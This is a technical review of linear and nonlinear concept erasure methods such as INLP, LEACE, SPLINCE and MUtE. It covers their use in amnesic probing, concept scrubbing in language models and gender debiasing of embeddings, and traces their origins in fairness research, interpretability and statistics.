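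### Repeating the experiments with smaller edits

*LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on BERT using 18 coarse part-of-speech tags and without masking any words, erasing the tags from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than a constant guess, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. INLP harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6 of 12, whereas LEACE did little harm up to layer 8 and the most at layer 11. *LEACE* concludes that the effect of part of speech on BERT's predictions is concentrated in layer 11, although linear probes predict it best from earlier layers.

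It is less clear that INLP had pointed to the wrong layer. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP on text without hidden words, and they too found the largest effect at layer 11, a loss of about 41 percentage points. At each layer, they compared INLP with removing the same number of random directions. The random control in *LEACE* removed only 18 dimensions, which is a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP, which removes hundreds. The peak at layer 6 may therefore show where BERT is most sensitive to losing that many dimensions of any kind. The choice of text also matters, since Elazar and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12 when the word was hidden.

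In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran the full procedure, including both controls, with three erasers on the last layer. The table shows word accuracy after each erasure, with accuracy after the matching random removal in brackets. Accuracy before erasure was 94.12%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
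|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 8.74% (4.67%) | 79.49% (93.98%) | 86.82% (93.71%) |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.60% (4.86%) | 65.39% (93.85%) | 70.96% (94.01%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95% (90.21%) | 86.87% (94.05%) | 90.18% (93.95%) |

INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more harm than INLP did. One of the two was fine-grained part of speech, for which the 2020 experiment had found a clear effect. INLP needed more rounds this time, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to random factors such as the starting weights. Mean projection and LEACE passed the random control every time. The figures come from single runs, but repeating some of them gave similar results.

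The better erasers make it more credible that BERT uses part of speech, but they also make the effect look much smaller. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points in the 2020 experiment. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated it, the drop was 21 points with INLP and 4 with LEACE.

Even the LEACE figure doesn't measure only how much BERT depends on the information. Mean projection and LEACE leave the same information in the vectors, yet for coarse part of speech, mean projection lowered accuracy by 7.3 points and LEACE by 3.9. BERT's final step was trained on unedited vectors, and it does worse the further the edit moves them in ways that affect its predictions. The selectivity control supports this explanation, because once Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had restored the labels and retrained the final step, accuracy was 96.80% after mean projection and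 96.79% after LEACE.

The random control has a related weakness because it matches the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the edit. A random direction usually contains little of the variation in the vectors, while the directions that separate parts of speech contain much more. In the experiments with hidden words, the average cosine similarity between original and edited vectors was 0.86 after LEACE removed fine-grained part of speech, but 0.97 after the random removal. Some of the extra harm from LEACE could therefore come from its larger edit.

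### Concept scrubbing

When a concept is erased at one layer, later layers may be able to recover it from what remains. Elazar and colleagues saw this in text without masked words. When they removed coarse part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

*LEACE* addresses this by fitting and applying an eraser at every layer in turn, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. INLP is unsuitable because it removes so many dimensions at every layer that the model outputs gibberish.

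The experiment covered seven models that write text one token at a time, three from Meta's LLaMA family and four from EleutherAI's Pythia family. A tagging program supplied the parts of speech. For each model, *LEACE* fitted the erasers on about four million tokens, applied them to the input of every layer and measured the prediction loss on another four million. The paper compared LEACE with full-rank SAL, the orthogonal method that also guarantees linear guardedness, and with removing as many random directions as LEACE removes.

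The loss is in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. At 0.69 bits per byte, a model typically gives a five-letter word and the space before it a probability of about 1 in 18. The probability is about 1 in 1,300 at 1.73 bits per byte and about 1 in 700,000 at 3.24.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
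| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column is a baseline that ignores the context and predicts each token from its overall frequency.

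*LEACE* takes these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The random control shows that the particular directions matter. Removing the same number of random directions made no measurable difference to LLaMA 7B's loss, while LEACE more than doubled it.

### How much of the loss is damage

Missing information alone cannot raise the loss above the word-frequency baseline, which is 2.66 bits in the Pythia experiments, because a predictor with no clues from the context could still use word frequencies. But the loss after LEACE was 3.57 bits for Pythia 6.9B and 3.20 for Pythia 12B, so part of it must come from the rest of the network making poor use of what remained after erasure.

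LEACE raised the loss of Pythia 6.9B by 2.93 bits, from 0.64 to 3.57. The missing information can explain at most 2.02 of these bits, enough to raise the loss to the baseline of 2.66. The other 0.91 or more must come from the network mishandling vectors unlike those it was trained on and giving very low probabilities to the correct tokens. For Pythia 12B, this mishandling explains at least 0.54 of the 2.58 extra bits. The loss of Pythia 160M also ended up slightly above the baseline.

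These are minimum figures for the damage. A network can malfunction badly and still predict better than word frequencies alone would, so LLaMA 7B's loss of 1.73 bits may include damage too. The details of the edit also strongly affect the loss. On the same vectors, SAL and LEACE would leave the same information, yet SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24 bits. SAL doesn't adjust for correlations between entries, and it has no constant to keep the average vector in place, so it can shift every vector in the same direction. Small disturbances of this kind can add up over dozens of layers.

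*LEACE* attributes the difference to SAL's greater collateral damage and notes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. An experiment with LEACE could also overestimate it, because LEACE makes the smallest edit at a single layer, but a sequence of such edits is not guaranteed to do the least harm to the final predictions.

The differences between models are another reason not to treat the increase in loss as a measure of how much a model relies on part of speech. The increase was 1.04 bits for LLaMA 7B and 2.93 for Pythia 6.9B, though the two models are about the same size and do the same task. It was also almost twice as large for Pythia 6.9B as for Pythia 1.4B. The LLaMA and Pythia tests used different text, but a nearly threefold difference in reliance on part of speech is still hard to believe. Differences in how well the networks tolerate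 edited vectors seem at least as likely an explanation.

One way to separate the network's use of a concept from the damage caused by erasing it would be to retrain the network with the erasers in place, so it could adapt to the edited vectors. Any remaining loss would be a better estimate of how much the information helps the network, although the retrained network would differ somewhat from the one under study. *LEACE* mentions training with concept scrubbing as a possible next step. It also calls for experiments with much narrower concepts than part of speech, and for checks that scrubbing changes a model's behaviour in the expected ways.

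### A benchmark with known effects

The results of these experiments can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows how much BERT or LLaMA depends on part of speech. *LIBERTy* makes such a check possible by generating texts whose concepts it controls. Equations determine each concept's value and how some concepts affect others, and GPT-4o writes a text to match. The benchmark then changes one concept, recomputes any that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same fictional author and narrative outline. The difference between a classifier's predictions on the two texts measures the effect of the change, which an explanation method has to estimate.

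*LIBERTy* tested LEACE only on posts from an imitation medical forum, where the classifier predicts a disease from the symptoms described. LEACE's estimate is the change in the prediction after erasure. The table gives two scores for this dataset, an error and an ordering score. The error is zero for a perfect estimate. The ordering score is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a predicted probability.

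| Method | Error | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a classifier fine-tuned on the task | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Four other matching methods | 0.44–0.52 | 0.65–0.70 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Texts rewritten by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The matching methods look for an existing post that is similar except for the symptom in question, and compare the classifier's predictions for the two posts. All of them did clearly better than LEACE, whose ordering score is about chance. The comparison is slightly uneven because LEACE needs access to a model's internal vectors, so it ran on only three of the five classifiers. LEACE did better at ranking symptoms by overall importance. For one classifier, it placed two of the three most influential symptoms, dizziness and sensitivity to light, in its own top three.

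The benchmark's other two datasets concern job applications and violence against nurses, with concepts such as gender and race. *LIBERTy* interprets an erased concept as an absent one, so it left LEACE out of these datasets. A headache can be absent from a post, but changing gender means replacing one value with another, and erasing gender doesn't determine the new value.

LEACE does not quite produce the absence of a symptom either. If half of the posts mention a headache, LEACE moves their vectors, on average, to the mean of all posts, which is only halfway to the mean of the posts without one. It also moves the posts without a headache halfway towards those with one. If a classifier's scores are linear, each group's average score therefore changes by only half the difference between the two groups' averages, even if headaches are the only thing that distinguishes them.

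In this dataset, the disease determines the symptoms, so symptoms of the same disease tend to occur together. The average difference between posts with and without a headache therefore partly reflects other symptoms. LEACE removes some of their influence as well, and the estimated effect of the headache includes that influence.

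## Nonlinear recovery and loss of task information

Linear guardedness does not protect against nonlinear classifiers, which can still easily recover gender from word vectors after linear erasure. On the GloVe words, some do better than the small neural network that was 85.0% accurate after INLP. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, repeated the test with a linear SVM and a nonlinear one, which compares each word with training words by distance. INLP and R-LACE reduced the linear SVM's accuracy to about 55%, close to guessing, but the nonlinear SVM was still 94.42% accurate after INLP and 92.53% after R-LACE. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, recovered gender from GloVe and BERT vectors with more than 99% accuracy after linear erasure.

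### Equal means, different spreads

Suppose each vector is a single number and two groups are equally common. Half of group A has the value −1 and half has 1, while half of group B has −3 and half has 3. Both groups have mean zero, so the data is linearly guarded. But the absolute value is 1 for every vector in A and 3 for every vector in B. A neural network can compute the absolute value with two hidden units, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). It can then classify every vector correctly.

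No linear edit can hide this difference without destroying the data. Multiplying all the values by the same number changes both spreads in proportion, so they become equal only if that number is zero. With longer vectors, let S₁ and S₂ be the covariance matrices of the two groups. A linear edit P makes them equal only if

P(S₁ − S₂)Pᵀ = 0

If one group varies more than the other in every direction, the only solution is P = 0. A nonlinear edit could instead move A's values outwards and B's inwards until both groups have the values −2 and 2. This would make the groups identical while preserving the sign of each value.

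### A leak through predicted labels

A concept can also reappear in the output of a linear classifier. The classifier's scores are linear in the vector, but the predicted label is the one with the highest score, and choosing the highest is not a linear operation. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* points out that this undermines one of the original arguments for linear erasure, which was that a network's last layer is linear and so can't use gender if no linear classifier can detect it.

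A label computed from a linearly guarded vector can leak gender, even though the computation can't add to the total information about gender (the data-processing inequality). Linear guardedness concerns only the information that a linear classifier can extract, and a computation can turn hidden information into a form that such a classifier can read.

The paper proves that when the concept and the predicted label are both binary, the label leaks no more about the concept than the vectors do. The proof assumes that classifiers can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, so their loss depends only on the number of mistakes. A second classifier that sees only the label can repeat it, reverse it or ignore it, and in each case a single linear classifier could have produced the same output from the original vector.

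Equal means are not enough to meet this condition. In the earlier example where a threshold at 0.5 classified 87.5% of people correctly, the group means were already equal, so LEACE would change nothing. A yes-or-no classifier that used this threshold would still reveal most people's group.

With more than two labels, the leak can be complete. Suppose the vectors form four equally common clusters, at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The first and third contain only women, and the other two contain only men. Both genders average (0, 0), so the vectors are linearly guarded. Suppose also that a classifier for four professions has the weights (3, 3), (−3, 3), (−3, −3) and (3, −3). A person at (1, 1) gets the scores 6, 0, −6 and 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the first profession a probability of 99.5%. The predicted profession therefore identifies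 the cluster, and thus the person's gender. A linear classifier can recover gender from the predicted profession by giving the first and third professions a weight of 1 and the others a weight of −1.

The paper extends this to any data that flat boundaries can divide into regions with only one gender each. For such data, some multiclass classifier reveals gender almost completely. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but ordinary training would produce one only if the professions happened to line up with the regions. Still, the two-label theorem doesn't cover a classifier for 28 professions or the last layer of a language model, which has a label for every token in its vocabulary.

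### Erasing with kernels

One way to erase nonlinear information is to add features to the vectors and then erase linearly. If we add x² as a feature in the example with different spreads, it averages 1 in group A and 9 in group B, and a linear eraser can remove the difference. A kernel computes the inner product of two vectors' expanded features without computing the features themselves. The kernel (γx·y + α)² corresponds to six features for vectors with two entries, and the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) corresponds to infinitely many.

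Ravfogel and colleagues built a kernel version of the R-LACE game, which is possible because both players use the vectors only through inner products. Exact evaluation takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximated the features with a smaller set. The projected features may not match those of any vector exactly, so they trained a neural network to map them back to vectors whose features come close.

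The edited vectors were protected against classifiers that used the same kernel as the eraser, but classifiers with other kernels could recover gender. When Iskander and colleagues tested the method, their nonlinear SVM predicted gender with 96.20% accuracy, so the method gave no better protection than the linear ones. They add that the protection can fail even when the classifier uses the same type of kernel with different parameters.

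This makes sense if each eraser equalises only the averages of its own features. Suppose a third of group A has the value −2 and the rest have 1. In group B, a third have 2 and the rest have −1. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 2, so an eraser with a quadratic kernel has nothing to remove. But the mean cubes are −2 and 2, so a classifier with a cubic kernel can tell the groups apart. With a Gaussian kernel, equal averages would imply identical distributions if the edited vectors had exactly the intended features, but the approximations don't ensure that they do.

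### Moving vectors onto a curved boundary

Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), from Iskander and colleagues, replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network. In each round, a network f learns to give positive scores to one group and negative scores to the other. The method then moves each vector x to

x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

where ∇f(x) is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. With a linear classifier, this is INLP's projection. In the example with values of ±1 and ±3, the network could learn f(x) = |x| − 2. The formula then moves every positive value to 2 and every negative value to −2, which is the nonlinear edit described above. If the boundary is curved, a single step may miss it, and other boundaries may also separate the groups, so IGBP trains a new network and repeats.

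On the GloVe words, IGBP lowered the nonlinear SVM's accuracy to 69.89%, much further than the linear methods or the kernel version did. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell only from 0.400 to 0.387. IGBP does not guarantee that a new classifier will fail to recover the erased information, and 69.89% is well above the 50% expected from guessing. The linear SVM's accuracy after IGBP was 56.56%, slightly higher than after INLP or R-LACE.

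### Matching whole distributions

If the edited vectors have the same distribution in every group, no classifier of any kind can recover the concept. LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looks for an orthogonal projection that comes close to this. It minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the projected groups:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) within group 1 + average k(x, x′) within group 2 − 2 × average k(x, x′) between the groups

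Here k is a Gaussian kernel, which measures how close two vectors are. The MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In practice, training only makes the MMD small on a sample. As in R-LACE, rounding the learned matrix to a true projection can undo some of the erasure. A small MMD does not ensure equal means, so a second version, Cascaded LEOPARD, starts with an orthogonal form of LEACE. This version guarantees linear guardedness on the fitting data, but its protection against nonlinear classifiers has only been shown experimentally. Like any projection, LEOPARD can equalise the groups' spreads only by deleting directions in which they differ. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no number is best in every case.

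Saillenfest's *MUtE* avoids this restriction by giving each group its own invertible map to a common distribution. Each round rotates all the vectors and then adjusts every entry, separately for each group, so that it follows a standard normal distribution. With enough rounds, both groups converge to the same distribution if every vector goes through its own group's map. But a new vector's group is unknown, so a classifier has to predict it, and every mistake sends a vector through the wrong map. The guarantee therefore holds only if the classifier is never wrong, which requires the concept to be perfectly predictable from the original vectors.

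In Saillenfest's experiments, neural-network probes on the edited vectors did no better than always guessing the most common group. The table shows the effect on classifiers for professions in the biographies and sentiment in the tweets. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods that train neural networks to spread out the vectors within each group.

| Vectors | Profession accuracy | RMS gap by gender | Sentiment accuracy | RMS gap by race |
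|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 0.164 | 75.8% | 0.156 |
| FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 | 73.3% | 0.079 |
| KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 | 73.1% | 0.084 |
| MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 | 71.0% | 0.094 |

MUtE preserved much more information about professions than FaRM and KRaM, but slightly less about sentiment. On GloVe, MUtE left agreement with human similarity ratings almost unchanged (0.71, compared with 0.70 before), while FaRM lowered it to 0.53 and KRaM to 0.33. Even so, MUtE kept only 19% of each word's closest neighbours.

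### Learning an independent representation

Obliviator, the method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), trains a neural encoder to produce new vectors. It uses kernel-based measures of statistical dependence to estimate how much the new vectors still depend on the concept and how much they retain of the originals. If task labels are available, the training objective can also reward dependence on those labels. With too few passes through the data, the encoder may lose useful features. Training it briefly without the erasure term first can help, but doing this for too long can make the new vectors too complex for the smooth functions that the method uses to detect the concept.

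Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder instead. An encoder turns the vector x into an edited vector z, and a decoder d has to reconstruct x from z and the concept label c. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises

average of ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ × HSIC(z, c)

where HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) is a kernel-based measure of dependence. With a suitable kernel, its true value is zero only if z and c are independent.

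Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, then z keeps all the information in x apart from the concept. The theorem assumes this independence, so it does not show that training erases the concept. They acknowledge that training may not reach either condition. The theorem also assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of the concept, which is false for gender and profession. In a simulation, small violations of this last assumption did only a little harm.

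The results in the table are from Simai and colleagues' own comparison on the biographies. They chose settings at which both methods left about the same gender accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without task labels.

| Source of the vectors | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
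| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder did better than Obliviator on all four models without using profession labels. But its low gender accuracy was measured with particular classifiers, and Elazar and Goldberg's experiments showed how much such results can depend on the classifier.

### Why complete erasure lowers accuracy

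Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the task is associated with the concept. If the edited vectors are independent of gender, so is any label computed from them. A classifier must then assign each profession to equal shares of women and men. Suppose again that 6% of women and 1% of men are nurses, and that there are as many women as men. Whatever share the classifier labels as nurses, it will mislabel at least 2.5% of people.

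Even complete erasure doesn't prevent leaks within a profession if the edited vectors keep some information about an associated task. The conflict that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves for linear guardedness also holds in this case.

### Keeping the covariance with the task

Linear erasure also removes information about related tasks. In the running example, the covariance matrix is S = [2 1; 1 2], and the group means differ along (1, 0). Suppose the vectors' covariance with a task label points along (1, 1). LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂), so the edited vector depends only on x₂. A linear regression on x₂ explains three quarters as much of the task label's variance as a regression on both x₁ and x₂.

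Pont and Garth call this kind of loss "interference". It is the fraction of a task probe's advantage over a constant guess that disappears when LEACE erases the concept. With squared error, the interference in the example is 0.25.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proposes a method that it calls SPLICE and later papers call SPLINCE. It keeps LEACE's condition for linear guardedness and adds another:

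PΣ = 0 and PT = T

Here T is the cross-covariance matrix of the vectors and the task labels. The second condition keeps this covariance unchanged. Earlier methods for protecting task information had given up linear guardedness. SPLINCE makes the smallest change to the vectors of any affine edit that satisfies both conditions, and it again has a closed-form solution.

In the example, SPLINCE must send (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged, so it maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. The two edits are the same only if the concept's and the task's directions are perpendicular after whitening, as they would be here if T's direction were along (1, 2).

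The extra condition requires a large edit when the two directions are close together, so SPLINCE works worst when the task and the concept are hardest to separate. If T pointed along (1, 0.1), SPLINCE would map (x₁, x₂) to (10x₂, x₂), for a mean squared change of 182. If T were parallel to (1, 0), no edit could satisfy both conditions.

SPLINCE does not recover the information that LEACE loses. In the example, (x₂, x₂) contains no more information than (x₂/2, x₂), so the regression still loses a quarter of its explanatory power.

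The paper proves that the choice between SPLINCE, LEACE and SAL affects a linear classifier only if the classifier stays fixed or is retrained with a penalty on large weights. Suppose a fixed classifier computes the score x₁ + x₂. After LEACE the score is 1.5x₂, and after SPLINCE it is 2x₂. SPLINCE preserves the score's covariance with the task, while LEACE reduces it by a quarter. If the task has two classes, SPLINCE therefore also preserves the gap between their average scores. But it raises the variance of the score from 6 to 8, so the scores separate the classes less clearly than before.

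The paper compared SPLINCE with LEACE and SAL in both situations. On the biographies, when retraining included a penalty, it reports better fairness when gender and profession were strongly imbalanced. For language models whose last layer stayed fixed, it reports that SPLINCE removed stereotypes while keeping related facts. One of the benchmarks was WinoBias, which tests whether a model uses gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that SPLINCE also can't avoid leaks within a task class, because it preserves the linear task signal.

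Pont and Garth try to reduce interference between the unwanted concept and the task before erasure. They train a transformation of the vectors to separate the two, then apply an existing eraser. A reversible linear transformation would not help, because LEACE would remove the corresponding direction and leave the same linear information. The transformation therefore has to be nonlinear or discard information. Across their datasets and erasers, this step raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 percentage points, while the concept remained about as easy to recover as with the eraser alone.

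## How much the methods owe to fairness research and to mechanistic interpretability

Fairness and interpretability researchers both use linear concept erasure today, so current use doesn't show which field created it. Better evidence is in the four main papers' stated aims, the concepts erased in their tests, and the earlier work they build on.

| Method | Stated aim | Concepts and test data | Institutions | Earlier work behind the method |
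|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing (2016) | Reduce gender bias in word embeddings and keep them useful | Gender in Google News word vectors | Boston University, Microsoft Research | Research on discrimination by classifiers |
| INLP (2020) | Control what representations encode | Gender in GloVe words and biographies, race in tweets | Bar-Ilan University, Allen Institute for AI | The 2016 projection, adversarial training |
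| R-LACE (2022) | Stop linear predictors from recovering a concept | Gender in GloVe words and biographies, features of faces in photographs | Bar-Ilan University, Allen Institute for AI, ETH Zürich | Adversarial training, INLP, generalised linear models |
| LEACE (2023) | Improve fairness and interpretability | Gender in biographies, part of speech in several kinds of text | EleutherAI, Bar-Ilan University, ETH Zürich, Booz Allen Hamilton | Guardedness, least squares |

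The 2016 paper is about fairness throughout, but the later ones are harder to classify. Ravfogel and colleagues opened the abstract of their 2020 INLP paper by saying that control over representations is useful "especially in light of the challenge of interpreting these models". For their first examples, they imagined a word vector that ignores tense or part of speech, and a classifier that judges how formal a text is without regard to its topic, neither of which concerns fairness. Yet all their experiments concerned gender or race, and they called fairness their empirical focus.

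In the R-LACE paper, "interpretability" mostly refers to an advantage of the method itself. Ravfogel and colleagues preferred linear projections partly because people can inspect what a projection removes. Near the end, they mentioned the analysis of neural networks as one of the uses that concept subspaces have had "beyond bias mitigation".

*LEACE* mentions both fairness and interpretability in its abstract and gives an example of each: preventing a classifier from using gender or race, and removing a concept to see how a model's behaviour changes. Its experiments are mostly about interpretability. The experiment on biographies concerns gender bias, while the BERT and concept-scrubbing experiments test how much language models rely on part of speech.

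### What fairness research contributed

Social scientists partly inspired the 2016 paper. One of its co-authors credits three colleagues in particular, Nancy Baym, Tarleton Gillespie and Mary Gray, in Social Media Collective's *Amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016). While computer scientists were celebrating word embeddings for solving puzzles such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", the team wrote a short program to find the best "he is to x as she is to y" analogies, and it turned up the stereotypes.

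Bolukbasi and colleagues also took concepts from research on discrimination. Their distinction between direct and indirect bias follows Pedreshi and colleagues, who had applied it to the rules of classifiers. They took a second distinction from Feldman and colleagues, between achieving fairness by changing the data and by changing the algorithm, and placed their own method closer to the first. Every later eraser works this way too, since it changes the vectors and not the model.

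The vocabulary also comes from fairness research. The INLP paper's subtitle is "Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection", and "protected attribute" is a term from the study of discrimination. *LEACE* says it borrows the concept of guardedness from Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell's paper on log-linear guardedness, which examined what guardedness implies for fairness.

Fairness researchers also built the main test for the later methods, a dataset of biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. Adam Kalai co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the 2016 paper on debiasing word embeddings.

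Perhaps the most important contribution from fairness research was criticism of earlier methods. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg showed that a new classifier can recover attributes after adversarial training. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that hard debiasing leaves words clustered by gender. All three researchers then helped develop INLP, with two co-authors, as a replacement for both approaches. Their criticism also changed what counted as success. After 2019, a method had to keep classifiers trained on the edited vectors from recovering the attribute, as well as make "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she".

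### Probing researchers were often the same people

Some of the same researchers worked on both fairness and interpretability, so the early methods can't be credited only to fairness research and LEACE only to interpretability. Elazar, Ravfogel and Goldberg used INLP for amnesic probing, which tests whether BERT uses a property, in the same year that they introduced it. Ravfogel and Goldberg also co-wrote a 2021 study of whether language models use their representations of relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The remark about interpretation in the INLP abstract therefore described work that the group went on to do.

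Probing directly influenced LEACE. *LEACE* explains that Elazar and colleagues could erase a concept at only one layer at a time because INLP damages too much else, and it cites Kumar and colleagues' evidence of that damage. Its standard for a good edit, an intervention that changes one thing and keeps everything else fixed, comes from the study of causation. For this standard, it cites a book by the philosopher James Woodward and a 2020 paper on "surgical intervention" in neural models.

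But fairness researchers also had their own reasons to want smaller edits. Bolukbasi and colleagues explicitly aimed to keep the embedding useful. In the 2022 experiments with frozen BERT, removing 100 dimensions with INLP lowered the accuracy of profession predictions from 79.14% to 71.94%. That drop was reason enough to look for a better projection, and Ravfogel and colleagues found one without running any amnesic-probing experiments. Probing made the need for small edits stricter, because damage to other information can ruin a probing experiment.

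### What statisticians already had

Much of the mathematics is older than any of these communities. Partial least squares (PLS), which the R-LACE paper traces to Wold (1973), predicts a label from many correlated measurements. It first finds the direction that has the greatest covariance with the label, then searches for further directions in what remains.

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed in 2020 that PLS resembles INLP. Both methods find one direction after another, but PLS keeps the directions and INLP removes them. They considered PLS less suited to classification because it maximises covariance, whereas INLP can use any classifier. The equal-means theorem shows that covariance is the right thing to target when erasing a category, even if they were right about predicting one.

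Ordinary PLS is still not an eraser. In the running example, the covariance matrix of the vectors is [2 1; 1 2] and the means of women and men are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Only the first entry covaries with gender, so PLS chooses it as the first direction. Before searching for a second direction, PLS subtracts from each entry its linear prediction from x₁, which turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂ − x₁/2). The group means are now (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), so a linear classifier can still detect gender. This is useful for predicting gender, because the second entry now adds information. An eraser must instead project out the first direction, which gives (0, x₂).

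Regression residuals are a closer precedent. Statisticians have long used them to remove the effect of an attribute from measurements. Oracle LEACE is essentially this technique, but the main formula in *LEACE* has to work without each vector's label.

One of the paper's two proofs of that formula uses the standard geometry of least squares. It treats every weighted sum of the vector's entries as a point in a space where covariance is the inner product. The sums uncorrelated with the label form a subspace, and LEACE replaces each entry of the vector with the nearest point in that subspace.

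In the running example, the covariance of ax₁ + bx₂ with the label is a, so the sums uncorrelated with the label are the multiples of x₂. LEACE puts the multiple closest to x₁, which is x₂/2, in the first entry. This projection is oblique in the space of the vectors but orthogonal in the space of random variables. The paper's references include lecture notes from a Berkeley electrical engineering course that treat random variables this way.

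Part of the equal-means theorem was also already known. *LEACE* acknowledges that, for least-squares regression, the best weights are well known to be zero exactly when the covariance is zero. Its new results are that the same condition applies to every convex loss when the labels are categories, and that one edit is the smallest in every norm.

Statisticians in the 1970s already had most of the mathematics these results need, but they had little reason to ask how to make vectors useless for predicting one thing while keeping them useful for everything else. Partial least squares (PLS) and related methods are tools for finding the directions that matter and using them.

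### Where mechanistic interpretability comes in

Two of the 44 references in *LEACE* clearly come from mechanistic interpretability research: Elhage and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and Neel Nanda's 2023 post about Othello-GPT, a network trained on the board game Othello. *LEACE* cites both, along with Wu and colleagues' 2023 study of the language model Alpaca, for the claim that networks "can be usefully described as encoding features in linear subspaces".

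The claim gives a reason to expect a linear eraser to work on a deep, nonlinear network, which the equal-means theorem alone does not. *LEACE* gives this claim as the reason for trying concept scrubbing.

But the theorem and the formula would hold even if networks stored nothing linearly. The paper also doesn't treat linear encoding as a law. It leaves open whether a network trained with scrubbing in place would learn to encode the protected attribute in a completely nonlinear form.

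Erasure research had also drawn the idea of linear features from fairness research. In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues discuss a "linear bias subspace hypothesis", which holds that some linear subspace contains all the gender bias in a set of vectors. They attribute it to the 2016 paper and to Vargas and Cotterell's 2020 test of it, and add that it can extend to any concept. Fairness researchers had therefore stated and tested a version of the assumption before Elhage and colleagues wrote about transformer circuits. The mechanistic work gave reasons to expect linear features throughout a deep language model, where the evidence from word embeddings was less relevant.

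Whether the methods count as "mechanistic" depends on what the word means. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses. The narrow technical sense covers studies that make causal claims about how a model works, and the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense refers to the movement that grew up around Olah and others, and the broad cultural sense covers interpretability as a whole.

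Amnesic probing meets even the narrow technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, because it intervenes on BERT's vectors to find out what the model uses. INLP and R-LACE don't meet the narrow cultural definition, since both came from researchers in natural language processing. Using a technical definition to credit mechanistic interpretability with linear erasure therefore credits the movement with work by people outside it. LEACE is a mixed case because Nora Belrose and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI wrote it with two researchers who had also co-written R-LACE.

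### A historian removes gender from professor reviews

Gender directions were also projected out of word embeddings outside research on fair algorithms. Ben Schmidt, who describes himself as mainly a cultural historian, published the operation in 2015, the year before Bolukbasi and colleagues. His *Rejecting the gender binary* used a word2vec embedding that he had trained on about 14 million reviews from the website Rate My Professors.

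He used vector rejection, another name for projecting out a direction. He first showed that it can separate the senses of a word. In an embedding of old newspapers, he removed the directions of "cashier", "depositors" and "check" from "bank", and the nearest other word was then "river". He then removed two directions, he − she and man − woman, from every word in the reviews.

Before the edit, the words nearest to "she" included "lady", "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards, "he" was the nearest other word, and "guy" had risen from 1,826th place to about sixth. "Professor" had replaced "teacher" on the list, which Schmidt attributed to students using the grander title more readily for men. "Bossy" moved closer to "arrogant" and "cocky".

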